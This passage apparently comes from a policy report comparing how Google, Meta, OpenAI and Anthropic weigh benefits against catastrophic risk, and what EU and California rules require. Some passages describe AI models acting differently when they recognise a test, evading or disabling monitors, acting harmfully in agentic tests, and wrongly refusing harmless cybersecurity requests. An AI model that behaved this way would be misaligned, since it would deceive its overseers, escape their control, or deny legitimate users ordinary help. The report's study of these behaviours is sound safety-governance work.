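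The argument is partly right. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of losing its weights. The chance of at least one theft is 41%. If one company reduces its own chance to 1%, the total falls by six percentage points to 35%, and if all five do so, it falls to about 5%. Acting together is much better, but one company acting alone still reduces the risk. A company acting alone would achieve more if its model were well ahead of the others, because thieves could not get the same abilities elsewhere.

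Google lets this reasoning affect how strict it has to be. Its security levels are recommendations for the whole field, and for research automation it emphasises that the field must adopt level 4. Under the acceptance rule, Google may use a lower level if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks. Google doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best-protected or the worst-protected of those models. If every company used the worst-protected model as its standard, none would have to improve its security.

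Google writes that its actual security may commonly exceed its recommendations. But it hasn't promised to adopt the stronger standard once its main competitors do, as a developer that sees a collective-action problem could. Anthropic has made a promise of this kind about its overall reduction of risk. Without one, Google would not be bound to adopt the stronger standard even if the rest of the industry did.

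### Who decides

Google has become less specific about who approves a release. In version 2.0, it named three internal councils that might approve its response plans, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. It named none in version 3.0, and in version 3.1 it added a three-sentence governance section that describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews.

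*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a member of GovAI's team in a personal capacity, calls this section thin because it does not identify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The paper also criticises the vague role of outside experts, whom Google involves "as needed", and suggests that Google publish reports on overall risk like Anthropic's. The paper still considers version 3.1 an improvement because of the TCLs and the stronger security. It tentatively welcomes Google's apparent choice not to write a separate document for regulators, so this framework presumably has to meet the EU's expectations on risk acceptance as well.

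The missing names matter especially for a rule that balances safety with innovation. A council of safety researchers and a committee of product managers could read the same safety case and disagree about how much delay or lost usefulness a safeguard is worth. OpenAI and Anthropic at least make clear that their chief executives have a final say. Outsiders can't tell who makes this decision at Google or whether anyone independent of the product can object.

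### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside record of Google's disclosures, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for the cyber CCL but not the CCL itself, and that Google kept its mitigations active. Under version 3.0, which applied at the time, this finding was enough to make the severe risk acceptable. Google did not need a safety case for cyber and did not have to weigh benefits at any step. The outcome therefore depended mainly on the judgment that the model fell short of the CCL, which depends on how Google estimates additional harm.

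Defensive use visibly affected access to Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September, Google presented the model as suited to coding, office work and "cyber defense" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Vetted defenders got it first, through Google's Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports Google's statement that the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world.

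Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) places the Fairwind Program in its chapter on mitigations, alongside training, monitoring and the enforcement of account rules. Google thus treats selecting users as a safeguard. The report's assessment of each kind of misuse includes threat models, tests against the CCL, independent external testing and a conclusion, but has no separate heading for benefits. The external testing goes beyond the framework, which guarantees it only "as needed."

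Version 3.1 supports restricted releases because small, private deployments may carry much less risk. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a small number of trusted testers if the governance function accepts the residual risk. Google could use the same provisions to give a model to any small group it trusted. Nothing in the framework favours people who repair hospital software over other trustworthy customers, or helps Google decide how much extra risk the repair work would justify when Google removes the guardrails for them.

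## Meta's Frontier AI Framework and its 2026 successor

Google treats publishing a dangerous model's weights as an exception to its security rules, whereas Meta intended to keep publishing weights as its normal practice when it issued its first framework in February 2025. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) said that the framework "takes into account the benefits" of the technology as well as catastrophic risk. Benefits could influence how Meta developed and released a model, but they could not justify releasing one whose risk was too high. In April 2026 Meta tightened how it classifies models and deleted the sentence that had let benefits influence these decisions.

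### Outcomes, scenarios and risk levels

In the 2025 framework, Meta (2025) started from the outcomes it wanted to prevent. It listed six, three involving cyberattacks and scams and three involving chemical or biological weapons. Each had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. (Three of these four terms reappeared in OpenAI's criteria two months later.)

For each outcome, Meta described threat scenarios that might bring it about. In one, a small group with little skill learns to carry out complex biological work. Meta then listed abilities a model would need in order to help, such as graduate-level biology and a talent for explaining technical material to non-experts. If a model had these abilities, Meta would test how much it helped with the scenario itself. The amount of help, or uplift, determined the model's risk level:

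| Level | What the model contributes | Meta's response | Who may use it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift | Release, with safeguards that depend on the tests and the release plan | Depends on the release plan |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry out a scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |

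Meta wrote that the science of evaluation was too weak for a numerical definition of "significant". Experts would judge the uplift, and senior decision-makers would approve the result.

### What benefits could change in 2025

Under its main rule on benefits, Meta would "take into account both potential risks and benefits" when deciding how to develop and release models below the critical risk level. These included high-risk models, which Meta wrote that it would not release externally. For a high-risk model, benefits could therefore affect how Meta developed it and which safeguards it used to reduce the risk. Once the risk was moderate, benefits could help Meta choose between publishing the weights, sharing the model with a few partners and keeping it inside its own products.

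Meta did not use benefits to set any risk level, but defenders' work could affect one classification. The second cyber outcome was the exploitation of zero-days in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". As with Google's cyber level, the rating could depend on whether testers assumed that defenders also had the model, and Meta did not specify whether they should. Publishing the weights would have given defenders the model, which is an argument for open release and could also have lowered the risk rating.

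The framework also had a short section called "Benefits assessment", most of which explained why benefits are hard to measure. Access to advanced models clearly helps scientific research, for example, but other discoveries contribute to the same results, so the model's share is hard to value. Meta did not specify who would assess the benefits, what evidence they would need or whether it would publish the result. The section's most practical point is that considering benefits leads Meta towards safeguards that reduce significant risks "without also eliminating the benefits". This point is about how to design filters and other safeguards, and it gives no reason to accept more risk.

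### How firm the critical level was

Meta's framework barred the release of any model that reached the critical risk level, even if the model also had benefits such as curing diseases.

However, few models would have qualified as critical. A model would "uniquely enable" a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without it. Suppose Meta and a rival each had a model that could guide a small group through making a known chemical weapon. Meta's model would not be critical, because the group could use the rival's. Strictly speaking, it would not be high either, because that level covered only models that did not enable a scenario. Meta would presumably have called it high anyway, but Meta would not have had to stop development, because the rival's model was available.

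Meta could also reclassify a critical model by revising the scenarios in its framework. When a model appeared to enable one of them, Meta would pause and look for remaining barriers to the catastrophe, such as the difficulty of getting restricted materials. If it found any, it would add new scenarios, and the model could move down to high. This is reasonable in principle, because completing one step towards a weapon doesn't produce the weapon. But Meta would be changing its criteria after seeing that its model had met them.

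### The case for publishing weights

Meta's economic argument is that free access to expensive technology lets more people compete and build useful products. Meta also considers open source essential to America's national security, because the United States is competing to lead in AI, and expects to manage risk better when outsiders can test its models independently. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's founder and chief executive, Zuckerberg, argues more broadly for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and distrusts the idea that AI is safe only if a few institutions control it.

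The main objection, as with Google's exception for open weights, is that Meta cannot recall released weights. Outside testing is a benefit, but much of it happens after release. If outsiders then find a dangerous ability that Meta missed, Meta can only make its next model safer, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model. Users can also leave out some of the safeguards Meta listed in 2025, such as misuse filters and blocking by country, or retrain the model to weaken its refusals.

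In an invented example, Meta's tests have a 5% chance of missing an ability that causes 10 units of harm a month. If Meta runs the model itself and fixes the problem in two months, the expected harm is 5% of 20, or 1 unit. If the weights are public and the harm lasts three years, the expected harm is 5% of 360, or 18 units. Open release would need to bring at least 17 units of extra benefit to offset the added harm. It might, because the benefits last too. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if Meta raises its prices or shuts down its service.

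The balance-of-power argument is more convincing for software than for biological weapons. Thousands of defenders can use a model to repair their own systems, and each repair blocks some attacks. With a pathogen, one attacker may be enough, and the people at risk can't protect themselves by running the same model.

### What changed in version 2

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the second version of the policy. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described it the next day as "significantly updated and more rigorous". This is largely true of how Meta classifies models and reports on them, but some of the limits became looser or less precise.

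| Subject | Version 1.1 | Version 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High level | Significant uplift without enabling a scenario | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario | Stricter; closes the gap for models that enable a scenario but are not unique |
| Critical level | Model uniquely enables a scenario | Also covers models whose continued development could substantially contribute | Stricter |
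| Response to high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Mostly a new label |
| Response to critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Weaker |
| Staff access to high and critical models | A research team or a few experts | "Heightened access controls" | Less specific |
| Baseline for a new danger | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Stricter |
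| Zero-day outcome | Attackers exploit flaws before defenders patch them | Exploitation causes mass casualties or significant financial loss | Removes defenders' speed from the definition |
| Benefits in decisions | Count for models below critical | No such rule | Removed |
| Benefits assessment | General discussion | Almost identical | Unchanged |
| Open release | Meta intends to continue it | Publishing weights is a benefit where the framework allows it | Intention removed |
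| Loss of control | Not covered | Two outcomes | Added |
| Decision-makers | "A leadership team" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | More specific |

Version 2 weakens Meta's response to high risk less than it appears to. Under version 1.1, Meta could already release a high-risk model after reducing its risk to moderate. Version 2 keeps that condition but also requires Meta to define, implement and validate the safeguards before release.

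The change at the critical level matters more. Meta replaced the instruction to stop with conditions for continuing. The table of thresholds allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define. Elsewhere in version 2, Meta requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This second condition is clearer and would be better in the table.

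This requirement sets a limit on releases that benefits cannot override. Meta may release a high-risk or critical-risk model only if safeguards make it no more dangerous than a moderate-risk one, which by definition could not substantially contribute to any scenario. OpenAI had a similar limit until 2025.

The strength of this ceiling depends on how Meta tests the safeguards. In Meta's one example, which uses BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse requests that could help someone make biological weapons, an acceptable model must respond safely at least 80% of the time. When attackers use typical techniques to get around its refusals, the minimum falls to 40%, so up to 60% of its responses could be unsafe. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them for more dangerous models. Outsiders can at least see these figures and object to them, whereas OpenAI does not publish its pass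 marks.

Like OpenAI and Google, Meta now also leaves out competitors' models when it judges whether a danger is new. But the glossary still defines uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people, as comparisons with people who can use "existing AI models". Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with textbooks, 40% with existing AI and 45% with Meta's new model. The new model's uplift is 35 percentage points over textbooks but only 5 over existing AI. Meta should specify which comparison counts, because the choice could decide whether a model is rated high or moderate.

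The change log does not mention that the rule on benefits was deleted. Meta still says it believes in considering both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and deploy AI, but it no longer connects this to any risk level. The nearest replacement is a note that final decisions on moderate-risk models "may also consider additional factors". These could include benefits, but could equally be public criticism or the cost of running the model. The wording of the assessment section is nearly unchanged, but AI's "tremendous potential" for benefits is now its "potential".

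### A duty to study defensive use

Version 2 is more specific about benefits in cybersecurity. When a model reaches the threshold for cyber abilities useful to both attackers and defenders, Meta promises to "rigorously study" how those abilities affect each group, given its actual motivation, funding and skill. Meta will also consider giving special access to defenders, such as major software companies and open-source projects. It wants to reduce unnecessary refusals and offer some sensitive abilities to trusted customers.

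The study would examine whether defenders can use a model as effectively as attackers can, a question the other three companies' frameworks largely leave open. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have the skill to repair it but not the time, while a criminal gang can pay people to work on an attack full time.

But Meta does not specify what it would do with the findings. The model's risk level stays the same even if they favour defenders, and Meta can still release the model if they favour attackers. One advantage is that the rating does not depend on an uncertain forecast. The findings would be most useful for deciding who gets access first, but Meta has promised only to consider alternatives and has not promised to publish the study.

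Meta is even less definite about biology. It sees potential benefits in giving trusted researchers access with fewer safeguards, but it discusses this under future research and sets no rules for choosing those researchers.

### Loss of control and the people who decide

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. It tracks two failures that could lead to loss of control. In one, Meta can no longer judge a model's safety before deployment, perhaps because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the other, Meta can no longer monitor a model in use because the model evades or disables the monitors.

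Meta examines a model more closely if, for example, it can reliably complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Meta then tests whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer or hide its behaviour from monitors. These abilities would presumably be valuable to Meta if they sped up its own research, but Meta does not count that benefit in the rating. Meta left AI containment, which failed at OpenAI in the Hugging Face breach, for further research.

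The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level and decide whether to deploy it. Either can approve a model under one passage of the framework, but another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Both also confirm changes to the framework and, along with an internal governance team, receive employees' reports of breaches.

Responsibility is now clearer, but the same two people set the rating and decide whether to release the model. They may also want the model to succeed. In September 2026, Meta's AI chief said publicly that the company's newest model was closing in on OpenAI's and Anthropic's (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta's board oversees compliance, but version 2 does not require its approval for a release, however large the risk before safeguards.

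### The Muse Spark report

Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, was also the first major test of version 2. Meta released the model in April 2026 in the Meta AI assistant and kept the weights private. *Life After Llama* called this a pivot from the strategy behind Llama, Meta's earlier family of open-weight models.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, runs to more than 150 pages. It has sections on weapons, hacking, jailbreaks and the model's personality, but none on benefits. Meta says it released the model because safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This is consistent with the framework, which requires these reports to explain deployment decisions but not to assess benefits.

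Meta rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk without safeguards as high, because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a threat scenario. It rated the cyber and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower. In a test of practical help with biological threats, Muse Spark scored 50.0 and an open-weight model from another developer scored 56.3. Meta kept the high rating, so it did not treat the other model as a reason to call its own safe, which is the result the stricter baseline should produce.

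The safeguards were strong on some measures. Meta AI gave safe responses to 98.0% of BioTIER requests, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4. Results on the model's own behaviour were weaker. In a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, Muse Spark acted harmfully in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta gives 50% or less as an example of an acceptable result for models with certain abilities. It published that figure just before it announced Muse Spark, so it may already have known that the model would pass.

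The report measures one way in which safeguards reduce benefits. Muse Spark by itself wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity requests in chat. With the product's extra protections, the rate rose to 30.3% in Meta AI's faster mode and 17.6% in its slower one. Such refusals can deny defenders ordinary help. An assessment of benefits could use these figures to estimate how much useful work the refusals prevented, and could also examine whether a narrower filter would be nearly as safe. The framework sets no limit on such refusals and does not explain how to weigh them against the attacks the filter stops.

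Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the same ratings to a version that uses several agents at once. The cyber rating changed with the next main release. Meta could not rule out high cyber risk before safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The model solved 92.9% of the puzzles in one hacking test on its first attempt, but only 0.5% of the tasks in a more realistic test. Meta added protections and offered the model to outside developers in July.

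That rating should have triggered the study of attackers and defenders. The July report has sections on misuse and mistaken refusals, but none on the study or on special access for defenders. Meta may have done the study privately. The mistaken refusal rate for cyber chat fell to 5.7% for the model alone, so defenders were probably refused ordinary help less often than before.

### The return to open weights

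In September 2026, Meta declined to tell Constantin whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. It returned to open release the next month. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, which Meta offered through its own services. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a large model that can run on two desktop computers. If Meta continues this pattern, the public can download useful models while Meta keeps control of the most capable ones.

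Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) cites wide access and progress in safety research as benefits of open release. It also reports that the model had extra safety training and met the release thresholds of the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The use of this framework suggests that version 2 of the Frontier AI Framework is no longer the current policy. Meta treats the benefits as a reason to publish a model that had already met the thresholds, not as a justification for higher risk.

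Open release requires different evidence from the earlier launch in Meta AI. Meta's April tests of Muse Spark excluded malicious retraining because users did not have the weights. Meta had also postponed a full assessment of novel biological weapons until a later deployment required it, even though it believed Muse Spark might pose similar risks in that area. Under version 2, Meta must consider attackers who retrain an open model and must try to measure the most they could do with it.

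Meta published detailed results in a model card when it released Muse Spark Open, but said only that the full evaluation report would come "soon". If it had published the report before releasing the weights, outsiders could have pointed out any danger Meta had missed while it could still keep the model private.

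## Companion frameworks written for EU and California law

When Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report, California law already required some disclosure on release day. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the day they deploy a new frontier model. They must also publish and comply with a safety framework. In the EU, the AI Act imposes duties on the same companies, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties.

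OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a second framework for EU and California law. OpenAI's barely mentions benefits, and Anthropic's public descriptions of its framework don't mention them. Neither law expressly forbids companies from counting benefits, but the EU text leaves much less room for them than the voluntary policies do.

### What the two texts require

The Code is a voluntary tool that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chairs of the drafting groups expected the chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the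 text.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law | Binding law |
| Companies | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations |
| Harm | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
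| Condition for going ahead | Risks must be acceptable, with a safety margin | None |
| Readers of the framework | The EU's AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary | The public, with redactions the company must justify |
| Mentions of benefits | A recital about the design of safeguards | The legislature's opening findings |

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. Another is its review of risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model. The law doesn't set a maximum risk or require a company to hold back a model it considers too dangerous.

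California's definition of catastrophic risk also appears to exclude cyberattacks in which criminals direct the model at each step, though it covers those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The Code covers both, because it counts any risk from "enabling" large-scale, sophisticated attacks.

In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature expects AI to bring advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, and calls for policy that balances benefits against risks. That advice is for lawmakers, and the duties the law places on developers don't mention benefits. A developer could still write a rule on benefits into its SB 53 framework, and it would then be legally required to follow that rule, as it would not be under a purely voluntary policy.

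### How the EU acceptance step works

The Code calls its central decision the "systemic risk acceptance determination". For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer then describes how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. It must also explain why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable.

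Next, it applies the criteria with a safety margin, and it may continue to develop, release or use the model only if the risks meet them. Otherwise, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compared the Code with companies' frameworks, summarised this step as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". The final text is weaker, because it requires the capability tiers to be measurable but not the acceptable level of risk, and it never defines "acceptable". A developer could adopt a numerical limit on risk, but the Code does not require even a loose one. METR cites a loose limit in its example framework, a published proposal to allow no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

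### Whether a benefit can make a risk acceptable

The Code does not list benefits among the grounds for accepting a risk. The developer has to estimate "the probability and severity of harm" and justify accepting the risks in its report on the model. METR's draft treats risk acceptance the same way, basing the decision on test results, risk modelling, the scale and probability of harm, monitoring after release, regulatory standards and safety margins.

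A company that wanted to count benefits could point out that the decision must take into account "at least" the information from the risk analysis, so the company may consider other information too. It could add that the Code aims to support innovation as well as safety, and that people often accept a risk because of what they get in return, as British safety regulators recognise.

The narrower reading is stronger. The Code requires companies to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and faster drug research neither assesses nor mitigates the risk of a cyberattack. A company would also have to explain how counting the research *ensures* that the cyber risk is acceptable, which would be difficult unless "acceptable" meant "worth it".

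Defenders' work, by contrast, can reduce the risk itself. The Code lists the "offence-defence balance" as a possible source of risk, so a developer may consider how far defenders would offset attackers' gains. But the safety margin has to reflect uncertainty about each source of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. It should also account for how accurate similar past assessments were.

In an invented example, a developer accepts up to 50 extra serious attacks a year. It expects criminals to carry out 120 more attacks with its model and defenders to prevent 80, for a net increase of 40. If slow patching could reduce the number prevented to 40, though, the net increase would be 80, and a margin that allowed for this would block the release. Uncertainty about the defensive benefit therefore counts against release, which it would not if the developer compared only its best estimates. But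 the Code does not specify how large the margin must be, so a developer could choose one too small to change the result.

Benefits have a clearer role in the design of safeguards. One recital encourages precise methods that reduce a danger while "maintaining beneficial capabilities", and gives the example of reducing biological risks without unduly limiting biomedical work. This supports using a narrower filter if it is as safe as a broad one, but not accepting more risk for the sake of research.

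The Code's examples of safeguards also include staged access for vetted users and tools that help others reduce the risk. Programmes such as Glasswing, Daybreak and Fairwind could qualify as either. A company running such a programme would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, however much the vetted users achieved.

The Code gives competitors' models a more definite role than it gives benefits. Its security requirements do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is an argument from marginal risk, since stealing the weaker model would give a thief little beyond what they could already download.

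### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its companion document on 28 May 2026. It serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary of a framework for the EU. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions in its introduction that capable models "create significant benefits", but its decision rule does not include benefits. Under section 2.3, OpenAI judges residual risk by the scale and probability of harm and by whether its safeguards are sufficient. It reviews the risk tiers and adds "appropriate safety margins".

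The descriptions of individual risks have also lost the favourable phrases they had in the voluntary policy:

| Risk | Benefits in the Preparedness Framework | Treatment in the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Protecting vulnerable systems; a duty to support cyberdefence at the High threshold | Three tiers, based on help to attackers or the model's own attacks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Discoveries and cures; a duty to support pandemic preparedness at the Critical threshold | Three tiers, based on help to novices and experts or on automation |
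| AI self-improvement and loss of control | Helpful capabilities sooner | Three tiers, partly exploratory, based on autonomy and evasion of monitoring |
| Harmful manipulation | Not tracked | No defined tiers |

The second and third cyber tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds, but the second tier drops the reference to the balance between attack and defence. That reference best supported the argument that patching would cancel out the danger. The companion also omits the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a rival is careless. Even if OpenAI used that clause, it would still have to find the remaining risk acceptable under the companion.

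OpenAI's rule is more precise in some ways. It now covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the voluntary policy's threshold for harm. OpenAI also has to document why a risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Anthropic's risk-benefit determination of February 2026 included no such conditions.

The acceptable level of risk is also unclear. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it, but the companion defines neither phrase. The companion's one example of a safety margin is that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is a sensible precaution against underestimating a model, but the Code also requires a margin for safeguards that fail, which the example does not provide.

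The companion falls short of the Code in two other places. The Code requires measurable tiers for four risks, including harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and defines no tiers for it. The Code also calls for a description of the safeguards needed at each tier, but OpenAI writes only that it tailors safeguards to the model and its use. The full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may fill both gaps.

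The companion refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides, so a benefit could still influence a release through the chief executive's final decision. But OpenAI would then have to justify the release in its report to the AI Office, and on the narrower reading of the Code it could use only arguments about risk.

### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the company's companion framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It sorts capabilities into tiers and describes safeguards, model weight protection and incident response. By July 2026, Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation among the covered risks.

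Neither description includes weighing benefits against risks, although a short description could omit such a rule. Anthropic explains that the companion is for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and reflects what the company thinks best practice should be. The risk-benefit determination is part of the voluntary policy, so Anthropic's most explicit rule on benefits appears to be outside the document that California law requires it to follow.

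This separation may be hard to maintain in court. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably also fits that definition. If the policy counted as a framework, Anthropic would be legally required to make the determinations it has promised, but not to make them well.

In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments. This is true of commitments in an SB 53 framework, since a company must publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. The company can still abandon a commitment openly, and the publication requirement may not cover a voluntary policy.

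The companion also covers cyber risk, which the voluntary policy does not. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it assessed the model's risks under both documents and reported the results together. Anthropic had earlier said that its restriction on Mythos Preview did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which leaves open whether the companion played any part. If it did, Anthropic could have said so and shown that a rule, as well as its own discretion, had kept the model from the public.

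### Google and Meta

Google has apparently chosen to use its Frontier Safety Framework for regulators as well, so its meaning of "proportionate" may conflict with the Code's. Google balances safety with innovation when it decides whether a safeguard has reduced a risk enough, whereas the Code calls for measures in proportion to the risk and does not mention innovation there. Google's exception for publishing weights when benefits outweigh risks would also not satisfy the Code, which requires the risk of an openly released model to be acceptable whatever its benefits.

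Meta's arrangement is less clear. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the Code with version 1.1 of Meta's voluntary Frontier AI Framework. The most likely document for the same duties today is the second version of that framework, or the successor that Meta cited when it released Muse Spark Open. The second version no longer says that benefits count in release decisions, so on this point it is closer to the Code than Google's is.

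### What regulators can see and punish

California relies mainly on public disclosure. Companies must publish their framework and a summary of each model's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A company may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Companies send assessments of risk from internal use confidentially to a state emergency office, so the public may learn little about an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

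The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and the company's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A statement based on Anthropic's mistaken belief that its biological filters were running everywhere might be exempt, depending on whether Anthropic should have checked.

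SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk can apply when a company claims that giving a model to defenders lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The ban probably does not cover a false claim that the model speeds up drug research, because that claim is not about risk.

Only California's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company the law covers in full. Whistleblower protection may matter more, because employees who assess the risk of serious incidents can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and they may know why a company really released a model.

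The EU's Code gives the regulator more information than the public. Companies that follow it send the AI Office their full framework and a detailed report on each model, including test results and an explanation of how they decided to proceed. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The fines enforce the AI Act, so they can also apply to companies that haven't signed the Code.

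### Following the text and being right about benefits

These powers are better suited to checking whether a company followed its own framework than whether its claims about benefits are sound. Suppose a company promises in its California framework to compare the attacks its model will enable with those defenders will prevent. It forecasts 600 prevented attacks and releases the model, but defenders prevent only 60. The company has still followed its framework, and if the forecast was reasonable and made in good faith, the company has not made a false statement either.

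Under the Code, the same forecast would be part of the risk estimate. The company would have to justify it to the AI Office, allow for error and name the conditions under which its reasoning would fail, such as patching that took twice as long as expected. If one of those conditions occurred, the company would have to update its report and might have to restrict the model. The AI Office could therefore challenge the forecast before and after release.

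The Commission's own tests would help with only half of that forecast. They can measure how well a model attacks software and how easily users get past its safeguards, but not how many hospitals will install a patch. To estimate that, the AI Office would need records from software makers and defenders, which the Code does not specifically require companies to collect.

Neither text requires evidence of benefits that do not reduce the risk, such as new medicines. A company that relied only on the Code's grounds for accepting a risk would not need to provide any. But if such a benefit had decided a close case, the justification sent to the regulator would discuss only risk, and the regulator would have to learn the real reason from the company's internal records or from an employee.
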